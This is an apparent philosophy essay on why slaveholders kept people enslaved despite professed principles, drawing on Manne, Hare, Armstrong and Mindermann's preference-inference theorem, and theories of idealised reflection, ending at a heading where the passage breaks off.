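Slaveholders might have had ordinary sympathy and still have failed to extend it to enslaved people because they did not think of them as human. In *Less Than Human* (2011), the philosopher David Livingstone Smith argues that most people find it hard to do violence to someone they recognise as a fellow human being, and that they overcome this inhibition by picturing other groups as nonhuman animals. In Philosophy Talk's *Human, Subhuman, or Both?*, he insists that he means this literally. If he is right, many slaveholders held a false belief about what their victims were.

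Kate Manne (2016), in *Humanism*, replies that people can do terrible things to others they know are human. She uses "humanism" for the view that cruelty usually comes from a failure to see the victim's humanity, and that people who do see it will find it hard to mistreat him. Manne accepts that recognising someone as human gives us some motive to be kind. But only a human being can be a rival, a traitor or an upstart in the full sense. Someone who can reason and make plans can also plot against you, despise you or take your place. If you see him as insubordinate, you will want to put him back in his place, and this wish may outweigh or cancel your sympathy.

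Her example from slavery is Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy, is helping Jim escape. Jim says he will save money to buy his wife, and if the man who owns their two children won't sell them, he will get an abolitionist to steal them. Huck is furious. He thinks of the owner, a stranger who has done him no harm, and decides to turn Jim in. On Manne's reading, Huck knows that Jim is a person, and is angry because a slave is claiming something that, by the rules Huck grew up with, belongs to somebody else. Huck gives up his plan after Jim calls him the best friend he has ever had.

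A novel can show only that such a mind is possible. Nomy Arpaly, another philosopher, thinks instead that Huck protects Jim because he has gradually come to see Jim as a person. Manne agrees that Huck could not have become Jim's friend without seeing this, but points out that it did not stop Huck from planning to betray Jim.

Real slaveholders left evidence of the same kind. Manne quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams's remark that the slave-owners who drafted the Bill of Rights didn't think they were committing bestiality when they had sex with enslaved women. They knew that the women were human, and so did Hammond. A note printed with his private letter of 1856, *James Henry Hammond to Harry Hammond*, says that in 1839 he bought an eighteen-year-old seamstress named Sally Johnson and her baby daughter Louisa. It says that he used Sally for sex, and began to use Louisa too when she was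 twelve. In the letter he told Harry, his white son, that he believed he was the father of Louisa's second child. He asked Harry not to let any of his "children or possible children be slaves of Strangers". But he would not free them and send them North, which he said would be cruelty, and he called slavery within the family "their happiest earthly condition".

Hammond had told Clarkson that slaveholders were generally kinder to their slaves than other men were to their wives, children and friends. If he believed that, he had little reason to fear what strangers would do to Louisa and her children. He may only have wanted to keep the family together, but it looks as though he knew more about slavery than he told the English.

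Livingstone Smith's answer to such evidence is that people who dehumanise others see them as human and subhuman at once. He thinks the victims seem monstrous because they appear human but are believed to have the inner essence of an animal. That would explain why a persecutor sometimes talks to his victims as people. Manne objects that this view makes rape harder to explain, since people usually shrink from what horrifies them. In the Second World War, Soviet propaganda told soldiers that the Germans were not human beings, yet those soldiers went on to rape at least two million German women. She doubts that the soldiers believed the propaganda very deeply.

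Their dispute about massacres is hard to settle, but on slavery Manne has the better case. Owners relied on abilities that only people have. When Jefferson wanted the nailmaker Cary sold far away as a warning, he expected the others to notice Cary's absence, imagine his fate and draw a lesson from it.

In an intermediate case, a person accepts that others are human but credits them with shallower feelings. Manne discusses the philosopher Raimond Gaita's story about a woman who has recently lost a child. She watches a Vietnamese mother grieving on television and says, "But it is different for them. They can simply have more." Jefferson made a similar claim when he wrote that Black people got over their griefs sooner than whites. Gaita takes the woman to have a settled view of what Vietnamese people are like. Manne suggests that she may be pushing away an uncomfortable awareness that they suffer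 just as she does. If Jefferson was doing that, his false belief about grief protected him from guilt, and arguing with him about the evidence would not have addressed his reason for holding it.

Whether slaveholders recognised their slaves as human depends on what that recognition includes. If it includes accepting that nobody may own the person, then slaveholders lacked it by definition, and its absence cannot explain why they owned people. If it means only seeing that the person thinks, loves and grieves, then many slaveholders had it. Humanism still has defenders, including Ng (2021), whose *Humanism* answers Manne but also argues against Livingstone Smith's approach. Manne's examples do not show that every slaveholder had bad values, since a man may see that his slaves are human and still own them because he is weak or misinformed. But Huck, until his change of heart, is a clear case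 of someone who is wrong about what Jim is entitled to and needs no other false belief about Jim to wrong him.

### Changing places with the slave

R. M. Hare, the Oxford philosopher who tied sincere moral judgement to action, thought careful reasoning could correct most people like this. He held that "slavery is wrong" is a recommendation and not a statement of fact, according to *Richard M Hare*, an introduction to his ethics. But it has a special feature, which he called universalisability. If I say I ought to keep this man enslaved, I commit myself to the same judgement about every case with the same general features, including an imaginary one in which I am the slave. I therefore have to imagine being in his position, with his wants and not my own, and ask whether I can still accept the judgement. Banneker had asked Jefferson to do much the same when he quoted Job.

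When owner B applies the test, freedom is worth 100 to him in the slave's position, and keeping a slave is worth 30 to him in the owner's. Both interests are now his own, so he has no reason to count one of them at a fifth of its value, and freedom outweighs keeping a slave by 70. Hare could reach this result without assuming that there are moral truths independent of our attitudes. If he was right, the low weight B gives the slave's interest comes from a failure of reasoning and imagination that reflection could correct.

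But a person can pass the test and still defend a wrong. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare imagined a Nazi who sincerely accepts that he too should die if he turns out to be Jewish, and called such a person a fanatic. Logic cannot refute a fanatic. He resembles what other philosophers call a coherent eccentric, someone whose strange values would survive full information and perfect reasoning. Hare later treated ideals as preferences to weigh with the rest, so B could hold out only if a society with slavery was worth more than 70 to him for its own sake. Hare thought that true fanatics were rare, and that most people who talk like them have not really imagined themselves in the other person's position.

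The defenders of slavery give him some support. Fitzhugh was willing to put white labourers under masters, but there is no sign that he wanted a master himself. Hammond faced an unusually exact version of the test, because he left one child as an owner and another, whom he believed was also his, as a slave. To pass it, he would have had to accept that his own father might justly have left him as a slave to a half-brother.

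Hammond could have avoided this problem by saying that people who would be happier with a master should have one, including himself if he were such a person. That principle is universal, and one doesn't have to be a fanatic to accept it. The argument then depends on whether enslaved people really were happier with a master, which is a question of fact.

Hare accepted this consequence. In *What Is Wrong with Slavery* (1979), he imagined an island called Juba, where a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for everyone's good and nobody suffers cruel punishments. People from the neighbouring island of Camaica, who are free but poor, regularly ask to become slaves on Juba. Hare argued that it would be right not to abolish slavery in such a case. But he thought it very unlikely that real masters would stay humane, and he held that slavery is wrong because in practice it generally increases misery.

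Calhoun described the South as if it were Juba. On Hare's view, Calhoun's great mistake was to believe his own description. Anyone who thinks owning people is wrong, however well the owner treats them, will feel that Hare judges Calhoun too leniently.

The founders who condemned slavery did not need Hare's test to reach that judgement. But they did not act on it, so we have to ask what their conduct shows about their values.

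### One planter, many explanations

A modern version of this question is whether a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do, as some AI researchers hope. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone is not enough, even if the observer knows exactly what a person would do in every possible situation.

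In their argument, π is a person's conduct, meaning what he does in each situation. R is his values, written as a number between −1 and 1 for every act in every situation. His way of choosing, p, turns those values into conduct and includes his biases, false beliefs and weakness of will. So π = p(R). The observer knows π and has to work out both p and R, which is like knowing that two numbers add up to ten and having to name them.

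The theorem states that for any conduct π and any values R, there is a way of choosing, p, such that p(R) = π. The proof is that p can ignore values and always produce π. Conduct alone therefore never rules out any values.

That may look like a trick, because nobody chooses in such a way. But there is another pair that is harder to dismiss by looking at conduct. For any way of choosing p, define −p as the way of choosing that treats any set of values as p would treat their opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

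−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

The pair (−p, −R) therefore predicts exactly the same acts as (p, R). Suppose we observe a planter in three situations:

| Situation | What he does | What he could have done | Values R: act / alternative | Values −R: act / alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | keeps everyone | frees them | +0.5 / −0.5 | −0.5 / +0.5 |
| A man runs away | pursues him | lets him go | +0.2 / −0.2 | −0.2 / +0.2 |
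| A Quaker writes to him | condemns slavery | defends it | +0.1 / −0.1 | −0.1 / +0.1 |

The planter may have values R and always pick the act with the higher number under R. He would then like both owning people and having a Quaker's good opinion. Or he may have values −R and always pick the act with the lower number under −R, in which case he wants above all to free everyone but always does the opposite of what he wants. Both accounts fit all three acts, and they will fit whatever he does tomorrow equally well.

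When two theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. By this measure (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R), because reversing the signs takes only a few extra instructions.

The simplest pairs are absurd. In one, the planter values nothing and acts by rote. In another, he wants each thing he does just because he does it. Anyone can write such a pair by copying out the planter's conduct and adding a short instruction. No pair can be much simpler, because one can always work out the conduct from the pair. A believable account of the planter is probably longer, because it has to specify how far convenience distorts his beliefs, how strong his will is and when it fails him. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the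 believable account is longer without proving it. Their results on simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since a strange enough language could make any pair look simple.

A wrong guess about R can lead to very bad results. Suppose someone who knew only the planter's conduct tried to act on his behalf. Whatever that person did, the planter might have had values by which the result fell short of the best possible one by at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would.

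A historian needs to distinguish between owners A, B and C, who all keep the people they hold, A from misinformation, B from lack of concern and C from weakness. The planter who always does what he least wants can be set aside, because nobody believes in him. Someone who argues that Henry must have valued his slaves' labour most, because he kept them for 26 years, has chosen B by assuming that Henry's conduct followed his values. This assumption is about p, and Henry's conduct can't prove it.

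Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and see their theorem as a case of Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" alone. They observe that people judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, and infer that people must share normative assumptions not learned from observation alone.

Watching more conduct helps once we have made some assumptions. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think, from his confident play, that he has the better hand. We could find out which is true by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only because we assume that she will then act on what she wants.

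### Evidence that narrows the choice

A letter is also conduct, so the theorem applies to it too. The negated planter would state the opposite of his values in his letters. What we learn from each kind of evidence depends on what we assume about the people who left it.

| Evidence | What we have to assume | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Private letters | people are franker when they have nobody to impress | that a man believed everything he said in public |
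| Regret | people do not go on regretting that they got what they most wanted | owner B, who cares little |
| No change after learning the facts | someone who cares about others acts on good news about them | owner A, who is only misinformed |
| Freeing nobody even in a will | weakness comes from costs a person feels now | owner C, who is only weak |
| Sacrifice | people do not give up a great deal for what they hardly value | owner B, who cares little |

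None of these assumptions is always true. Jefferson called his reply to Grégoire "soft" only when he wrote to Barlow, and Hammond described strangers as a danger only when he wrote to his son, so in both cases the private letter seems more candid. But people also deceive themselves in private, and Henry confessed to a Quaker whose respect he may have wanted. People can feel regret without giving anything up, and some enjoy it. Regret is better evidence when the person goes on to repair some of the harm.

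Sacrifice is especially useful evidence because we can measure it. Suppose an owner believes that freedom is worth 100 to the person he holds, and frees him even though it means giving up 30 of his own welfare. He must give that person's welfare a weight of at least 0.3. If he would still do it when it meant giving up 80, the weight must be at least 0.8. Inferring bad values from a refusal takes more assumptions than inferring good values from a sacrifice. If an owner refuses to give up 30, we can infer a weight below 0.3 only if he knew what freedom was worth to the person he held and had the will to act on that knowledge.

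Even a sacrifice can mislead us about a person's values. If Robert Carter feared God's punishment, he may have freed more than 450 people partly for his own sake. Coles's conduct is clearer evidence, because he gave up his home as well as his property and later gave land to the people he freed.

Several kinds of evidence together can rule out explanations that each kind alone leaves open. Patrick Henry gave no false belief as his reason for keeping slaves, which counts against poor information as the explanation, and the terms of his will count against weakness. That leaves wrong values as the best explanation of the will, provided that Henry knew his own reasons in 1773 and that weakness works as we have assumed. His long regret is the main evidence against this conclusion.

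Jefferson is harder to judge because he had false beliefs and, later, heavy debts. His advice to Coles is the most useful evidence about his values. He could have approved of Coles's plan without freeing anyone himself or losing money, so neither debt nor a weak will explains why he advised against it, though the comparison with Coles might have embarrassed him. His belief that freed people could not support themselves explains part of it. But by our values that belief could have justified only giving them guardians, not keeping them enslaved, so by those values he gave the enslaved too little weight. Whether he also did so by his own deeper values depends on whether, if he could not keep both, he would have given up his principle of equal rights, as Calhoun's generation did, or his way of life, as Coles did.

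## What idealised reflection would do to a slaveholder's values

We cannot ask Jefferson which he would have given up, his principle of equal rights or his way of life, but several philosophers have described ways to answer such questions. They imagine a person without his ignorance, haste and confusion, and ask what he would then want or approve of. They disagree about what else to change, and only some of their procedures would lead a slaveholder to favour freeing the people he enslaves.

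To compare the four faults, suppose that owner G has all of them. He believes that freedom would harm each person he holds by 10 units, when it would benefit each of them by 100, and he gives their welfare a weight of 0.2. He says that all men have equal rights but has never applied this at home. He also promised years ago to free his coachman and thinks he ought to, but he puts it off every spring. Freeing anyone would make him 30 units worse off. If he learned only the truth about freedom, his total for freeing each of the others would be (0.2 × 100) − 30 = −10, and he would keep them enslaved.

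### Six procedures for one planter

Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once. He is consistent, has no personal interests or passions that could sway him, and is otherwise a normal human being. The slaveholder, G, takes no part in this procedure, and the observer simply approves or disapproves of his act. The observer has no false beliefs about freedom and applies his principles to planters as well as kings. Weakness of will is not a problem for him, because he does not have to act on his judgment.

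Whether the observer would share G's weight of 0.2 depends on where that weight comes from. Firth ruled out any interest that can be described only by mentioning a particular person, such as G's wish for his own children to be rich. If G undervalues the people he enslaves because they are not his family, the observer won't share this fault. But the view that Black people count for less can be described without mentioning a particular person, so Firth's rule does not exclude it. Firth had to assume that a normal person with the observer's knowledge and imagination would not hold it. Richard Brandt objected in the 1950s that two observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently. If they disagreed about slavery, the claim that slavery was wrong would be false under Firth's definition. Smyth adds that we have no way to know what such an observer would believe. If an act's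 rightness depended on its consequences, the observer would have to know all of them until the heat death of the universe.

Brandt started from a person's own desires. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he described a "cognitive psychotherapy" in which someone repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind, while nobody praises him, threatens him or preaches to him. Brandt called the desires that survive this treatment rational. G's wish to protect people from freedom would not survive, because it depends on a false belief. Some of his contempt might fade too, if he had copied it as a child from a father who had no good grounds for it. A vivid picture of the coachman's life in freedom might even get G to keep his promise. But if his low regard for other people is so deep that no facts can shift it, it is rational by Brandt's definition. G would also have to picture the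 house and the dowries that slave labour pays for, which might strengthen his wish to keep them.

In 1986, Peter Railton imagined a person being advised by a version of himself who has full and vivid knowledge and makes no mistakes in reasoning. The adviser asks what he would want his actual self to want. In one of Railton's examples, a dehydrated traveller craves milk, but his better-informed self would want him to want clear liquids.

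G's adviser would know that G is weak-willed and could work around it, perhaps by telling him to sign a deed now that frees the coachman next year. But the adviser shares G's basic motives, so he would advise G to keep everyone else enslaved. He might even advise G not to read Banneker's letter, because it would upset him without changing what he cares about.

Railton meant this only as an account of what is good for G. To decide what is morally right, he asked what people would approve of if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. Counting interests equally means using a weight of 1, which makes G's total +70, so he should free everyone. But the equal weight is Railton's stipulation and not a result of G's own reflection.

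David Lewis (1989) held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it when we had the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it, and that to value a thing is to want to want it. To meet this condition, G would have to imagine a slave's life in detail, including the day the slave's children are sold. A man can know that sales divide families without ever having pictured such a sale. If that is why G's weight is so low, this exercise might raise it.

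Carlsmith (2023), in *Seeing more whole*, describes a similar exercise he calls "looking again". Someone who feels for a caged dog but not for a caged pig sits down next to the pig's crate and attends to what is happening to it. He may come to see that he cares about suffering and that the pig suffers too. If he still feels nothing, Carlsmith thinks he can choose to act for the pig's sake anyway.

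Lewis's procedure would not make G act on what he came to value. Patrick Henry wanted to live up to the precepts of virtue, so by Lewis's definition he may already have valued freedom for the people he kept enslaved.

Michael Smith's conditions in *The Moral Problem* (1994) are more demanding. He held that a person has reason to do what he would want himself to do if he were fully rational, which means having no false beliefs, having all the relevant true ones and deliberating correctly, which includes making his desires coherent and unified. A fully rational person is also never weak-willed, because he wants to do what he believes he has reason to do. Smith argued that when we talk about reasons, we assume that all fully rational people would want the same things for any given situation. If that assumption is right, G and the coachman would agree about slavery once both were fully rational,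 and it is hard to see how they could agree on 0.2. Smith accepted that there are no such reasons and no moral facts if fully rational people would still disagree. He hoped for agreement partly because people had resolved past disputes by argument, including the one over slavery.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described the search for reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgements to fit each other. They first leave out any judgements that they hold without confidence, make when frightened or upset, or have a personal interest in. In *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology* (2015), Lenman says that the judgements we end up keeping are those that stay stable under reflection and survive what we know from history and the human sciences, including facts about where the judgements came from. He thinks his fondness for children would survive learning that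 it comes from being a mammal. But he would give up his unease about a friend's cycling if he found that it came from a hypnotist who had taught him to feel disgust at the word "often".

| Account | Factual error | Reasoning error | Value error (the weight of 0.2) | Weakness of will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | removes it | removes it | removes favouritism towards himself and his family, but perhaps not contempt for a group | does not arise |
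| Brandt | removes it | removes it | removes it only if it fades when he faces the facts | may reduce it |
| Railton's adviser | removes it | removes it | leaves it | works around it |
| Lewis | removes it where it distorts what he imagines | does not address it directly | removes it if poor imagination caused it | leaves it |
| Michael Smith | removes it | removes it | removes it if all fully rational people agree | removes it by definition |
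| Rawls | removes it | removes it | depends on the judgements he starts from | does not address it |

### Equal rights and slaves

Smith and Rawls both rely on consistency to improve people's values. Carlsmith tests the limits of this approach with the example of a man who believes he treats all men equally and writes a document saying so, which helps to found a country. The man also owns a slave called Socrates. Since Socrates is a man, the owner does not treat all men equally. Carlsmith points out that the owner can conclude from this only that he was wrong about himself, not yet that he should free Socrates.

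Suppose G believes that all men have equal rights, and also that he may keep the people he holds as slaves. The two beliefs conflict if we grant that these people are men and that nobody may own his equal. G can make his beliefs consistent in any of three ways. He can drop the second belief and free the people he holds, as Edward Coles did. He can restrict the first to white men, roughly as Calhoun did. Or he can add an exception, such as that an owner may keep people enslaved until the state can free them all safely, which is close to Jefferson's advice to Coles.

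Which one he should choose depends partly on how firmly he holds each belief. The first three rows of the table show how much each of three men would give up, in made-up units, by revising his beliefs in each way. The last row adds a penalty for drawing a distinction he can't explain.

| | Drop the permission | Restrict the principle | Add an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man torn between the two beliefs | 6 | 4 | 3 |
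| A man devoted to slavery | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| A man devoted to equality | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Penalty for an unexplained distinction | 0 | 3 | 5 |

If the best revision is the one that disturbs a man's beliefs least, the man devoted to equality frees his slaves, the man devoted to slavery restricts the principle of equality to white men, and the torn man adds an exception to it. With the penalty included, the torn man frees his slaves too, because that option has a total of 6, compared with 7 for restricting the principle and 8 for adding an exception. The man devoted to slavery still restricts the principle, which has a total of 5, compared with 9 for each of the other options.

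The penalty changes the torn man's choice, but it does not follow from logic. Someone has to decide that race is an arbitrary place to draw the line, and Calhoun did not think it was. Carlsmith thinks anti-realists often assume too quickly that they know which distinctions are arbitrary and which intuitions are biased. Tracing a belief to a man's upbringing isn't enough to show that it is biased, because his better beliefs have causes too.

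Rawls's rule about personal interest looks more promising. G profits from the belief that he may hold these people, so it can't be one of his starting judgements. But a white farmer who owned nobody might sincerely believe that white men may own Black people, and the rule would not exclude his judgement so easily. The rule can also count against judgements that oppose slavery. When American colonists declared that all men were equal, they were arguing for their own independence, so they had an interest in that judgement too.

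### What reflection starts from

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that the result of reflective equilibrium depends on where a person starts. Someone who starts with bad judgements may end up with judgements that are consistent but still bad. They concluded that anyone using the method needs some independent reason to trust the starting judgements. Smyth makes a similar complaint about Rawls's method, and Elizabeth Anderson has raised historical doubts about it.

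Lenman accepts that the result depends on the starting point but thinks the objection assumes too much realism. He sees moral inquiry as less like science than like a political process in which people who have to live together look for rules that each can accept after reflection. They therefore have to start from their own judgements, which need not be correct in some further sense.

This reply works well for a community that already includes everyone its rules affect. A group of planters could reflect together for years and agree on rules that suited them, because the people they enslaved would not be there to object. Lenman says that the rules must survive the scrutiny of all of us. If "all" includes the coachman, G can't get agreement to any rule that lets him own the coachman. But G would have to accept that he needs the coachman's agreement, and a slaveholder's refusal to accept this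 is a large part of what is wrong with his values. Lenman admits that his account of moral inquiry includes a moral commitment, and he thinks it should.

Lenman is just as open about his own example of slavery, in which I make you my slave and think that your welfare and freedom hardly matter because of your race. He says that we make moral progress if you get me to see that race doesn't matter in this way. He explains good moral thinking as attending to the right things, and thinks we can only say what those are by making moral judgements. He also denies that coherence is the supreme value, since a person could become perfectly coherent by turning into someone they would now loathe.

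### Coherent eccentrics

Philosophers have imagined people whose values are terrible but perfectly consistent. Allan Gibbard described a coherent Caligula who wants only to make others suffer as much as possible. He knows all the facts and makes no mistakes in pursuing his aim. Reflection can't improve his values by exposing a conflict among them, because they don't conflict.

Derek Parfit's best-known example is milder. His hedonist cares about pleasure and pain like anyone else, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He will choose agony on a Tuesday to avoid slight pain on another day. Sharon Street defended the coherence of such people in 2009 and called them "ideally coherent eccentrics". *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses one of her versions, in which the man starts to care when Tuesday arrives at midnight, and regrets what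 he arranged. Street pointed out that his earlier and later selves are then in conflict, because the earlier ones plot to make the Tuesday self suffer.

Street asks those who find these cases absurd to imagine them in full. Someone who really had such values and no others would be so unlike us that we might stop being sure he was making a mistake. In her view, reasons come from a person's own values, so he would have reason to pursue his strange aims. Most real people have mixed values, including some sympathy for others, so reflection has other values to draw on.

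That is reassuring about Caligula but less so about slaveholders. Owner B does not enjoy anyone's suffering. He loves his family and gives an outsider's welfare a fifth of the weight he gives his own. Many people today would give up far less for a stranger than that weight implies. B is worse than most of them because he uses force to live on another person's labour. His values are so ordinary that we can't count on finding a hidden conflict in them.

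B can still be wrong by the standards of the people judging him, because Arbital ties the word "right" to what the speaker would conclude after extrapolation. A pill that made you want to murder children, for example, would not make murder right. But this doesn't change where B's own values lead, and after extrapolation he may still conclude that he should keep holding people in slavery.

### Could one mind compare the two lives?

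Most of these procedures assume that someone can take in a great deal of information and still judge well. Connie Rosati, David Sobel and Don Loeb all questioned this in the mid-1990s, mainly when discussing theories on which a person's good is what he would want if he knew what every possible life would be like for him. Some facts about a life are hard to learn without living it, but living one life can make it impossible to know what living another is like. For example, someone who remembers a hundred careers can't also know what it is like to have known only one.

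A week in chains wouldn't teach G, who has always been free, what slavery is like, because he would know that the week would end. To learn what it is like to be born a slave, he would have to forget that he was ever a master. To compare the two lives, he would then have to remember both, and his memory of slavery might not convey what it was like not to know that he had been a master. Rosati added that people with different characters take in the same information differently, so we have to decide what sort of person the informed G would be before we can say what he would want. The informed G might also have changed so much that it would be unclear why the actual G should listen to him.

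These are serious objections to a theory that ranks every life G could lead, but they matter less to whether he should free the people he holds. He doesn't need perfect knowledge of their lives to see that he has badly underestimated what freedom is worth to them, and he could also listen to people who had lived as slaves. If G believes that freedom is worth −10 to them and it is worth 100, an estimate of 80 would be a great improvement. But at a weight of 0.2, he won't free anyone unless he thinks freedom is worth more than 150 to them, so even an accurate estimate won't be enough unless his weight changes too.

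### The order in which he learns

Even if G takes in everything, the result may depend on the order in which he learns it, which philosophers call path dependence. Suppose he already knows that freedom is worth 100 and has two books left to read. One is a former slave's account of his life. It will lead G to double the weight he gives to enslaved people's welfare, unless that weight is already below 0.15, in which case he will dismiss the author as a liar. The other describes a slave revolt in which whole families of planters died. Fear will lead him to halve the weight, unless it is already above 0.3, in which case he will understand why the slaves rebelled and leave it unchanged. If the weight starts between 0.15 and 0.3, it will end up four times as high if he reads the former slave's account first.

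| Order | After the first book | After the second | Total per person | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former slave's account, then the revolt | 0.4 | 0.4 | +10 | frees them |
| The revolt, then the former slave's account | 0.1 | 0.1 | −20 | keeps them |

In both cases, G has read the same two books and has all the beliefs he needs about the value of freedom. Rereading the books makes no difference, because if his weight is 0.4 the revolt can no longer frighten him, and if it is 0.1 he will still dismiss the former slave.

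We could tell G about the other order and ask him to correct for it. Lenman's hypnotist example suggests that people sometimes give up an attitude when they learn how they got it. But the G who frees people may say that the G who keeps them enslaved was too frightened to listen, while the G who keeps them may say that the other was too sentimental to see the danger. Neither has any further facts to discover that would settle the disagreement.

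I don't know of any evidence that would settle how often this would happen to a slaveholder. The effect of the order might wear off after enough books, or nearly every order might lead to the same values. If so, path dependence would be harmless. The example shows only that full information doesn't guarantee agreement, even between two versions of one man.

### Choosing how to reflect

To avoid relying on luck, someone has to specify the order and the other conditions of G's reflection. Two years before *Seeing more whole*, Carlsmith argued that there may be no neutral way to do this, because there are many ways to improve a person and they may lead to different values. On the view he was criticising, what is valuable for someone is whatever his improved self would value. That means there is no right answer until we have picked a procedure, so we can't pick the procedure by whether it gets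 the right answer.

If we want to choose a procedure without relying on anybody's attitudes, full information is the most natural candidate, because G would then have nothing left to learn about the world. But the facts alone wouldn't settle a conflict between two things he wants for their own sake. Adding empathy, calm or impartiality would probably help the people he enslaves, though each of these also favours some values over others. An abolitionist would want G to reflect with strong empathy, and Calhoun might object that empathy would bias him.

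We could instead let G choose how to reflect. That respects his standards but lets him choose a method that protects his opinions. Calhoun didn't want the Senate even to receive antislavery petitions, and Hammond said he must stop reasoning with abolitionists who rejected his reading of the Bible. If they sincerely believed this was how to think, reflecting in their own way would have excluded some of the arguments most likely to change their minds. People can also be torn about how to reflect, just as they are about what to do.

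We can't just answer that Calhoun would choose a better method if he were wiser, because we would have to define "wiser", which is the question we started with. Requiring only that a person approve of a method after using it is too weak a test. Carlsmith notes that someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing, since it led him to care about them. Both versions of G in the table might likewise approve of the order in which they read.

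Carlsmith thinks idealised reflection can still be useful. Most reasonable procedures might agree on some things even if they differ on others, and he thinks a person can treat his possible improved selves as advisers without obeying any of them. This seems right to me as a guide for someone deciding how to live. If nearly every version of G who had heard from the people he enslaved wanted to free them, G would have a good reason to pay attention. But if Carlsmith is right that G must choose for himself which adviser to trust, G can choose one who tells him to keep them enslaved.

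### Rationality that includes moral reasons

Many moral realists would say that G's reflection hasn't gone far enough. They think being fully rational includes recognising what reasons there are, and that another person's suffering gives G a reason whether or not he cares about it. On this view, if G knows all the facts about slavery and still gives the enslaved a weight of 0.2, he has missed something, like someone who sees every step of a proof but not that the conclusion follows. Caligula can then be coherent but not fully rational, and reflection would correct G's values along with his beliefs.

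If realists are right about this, reflection under the best conditions would lead every slaveholder to condemn slavery. But we would need to know a good deal about moral reasons before we could use the procedure to find out whether slavery is wrong. To predict whether a fully rational G would free the people he enslaves, we would have to know how strong a reason their suffering gives him. The moral truth would explain the result, and anyone mistaken about that truth would also be mistaken about what a fully rational person would want.

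Smyth warns of a related mistake, in which a realist says that people supported slavery because they were irrational, but means by "rational" little more than having the right moral beliefs. That would restate the disagreement without explaining it.

The realist can accept that his procedure depends on moral truth. He never claimed that reflection makes slavery wrong, and he may still think that calm, informed people are the most likely to see that it is wrong. In 2005 David Enoch asked the realist's opponents why we should trust idealised attitudes more than actual ones. The realist can answer that we prefer to judge colours in good light because it helps us see what colour things really are. If there are moral truths, good conditions for reflection could help us see them in the same way.

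Someone who thinks that value depends on attitudes needs another reason. They can say that people want things under some description, and that G wants slavery partly because he misunderstands what it is. That explains why we should correct G's beliefs, but not why we should also imagine him with more sympathy than he has. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of such theories have missed that idealisation can play very different roles in them.

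### Why anti-realists also need ignorance

Relativists, like realists, need slaveholders to have been badly informed, because they appeal to idealised attitudes to avoid saying that slaveholders were right by their own standards. Smyth points out that they would otherwise have to concede a great deal, since support for slavery was almost universal before 1700.

His examples are Gilbert Harman (1975) and Street, who hold that an attitude doesn't count towards moral truth if it depends on ignorance of non-moral facts. A slaveholder's belief in his right to own people would then be false, even by his own standards, if he held it only because he was wrong about what those people were like. But this is the non-moral ignorance explanation again, so it faces the objections Smyth raised against the realist's version.

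His argument doesn't show that every kind of idealisation must fail. The anti-realist needs to know what would change a slaveholder's mind, which is not always what formed his opinion. A man might inherit his contempt without any reasons and still lose it after living among the people he despised. The anti-realist can also appeal to consistency and imagination. These might change G's mind, but we have seen that consistency leaves him several choices and that he might imagine a slave's life vividly without caring much more about it.

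Smyth also says that disagreement among actual people is no evidence about whether ideal reasoners would disagree. That seems too strong, because Franklin's change of opinion about Black children's abilities is at least weak evidence that more knowledge would have improved the views of other people like him. But Franklin learned only what a visit to a schoolroom could teach him, and nobody has observed what a person who knew everything would think.

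The anti-realist can therefore hope, but not assume, that most slaveholders would have condemned slavery after enough reflection. If owner B would have kept his values after such reflection, a relativist who ties moral truth to a person's idealised attitudes has to say that B's belief in his right to own people was true relative to B.

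## How opinion on slavery changed in fact

Nobody can observe a slaveholder going through idealised reflection, but we can ask what turned real societies against slavery. In 1750 few white people outside some religious groups thought slavery ought to end everywhere, yet in 1888 Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish it. If better information and more careful thought produced this change, they might have changed the founders' minds too. Otherwise, a theory of idealised reflection has to account for whatever did produce it.

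### A slave trader who knew the facts

John Newton, the English sailor who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", knew more about the slave trade than almost anyone who argued about it. He turned to God during a storm at sea in 1748 but went on trading slaves until 1754 (Leake, 2021, *What took John Newton so long to denounce the slave trade*). He then became a clergyman and preached about sin for decades before he published his condemnation of the trade in 1788. He confessed in it that he had found the work "disagreeable" but had felt no moral scruples at the time (Open University, *Wilberforce and slavery*).

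The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson opened a 2014 lecture on British abolition with Newton's story, which the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* retells. She argued that he looked back with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. The philosopher Agnes Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, doubts this. Newton may have changed his mind before the movement began, though historians dispute it, and he could have held his opinion for years before he dared to publish it.

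Newton's case is therefore better evidence of what did not change his mind than of what did. He had seen what happened on the ships and wanted to live a good life, but for at least six years this did not convince him that his trade was wrong.

### Arguments that both sides could use

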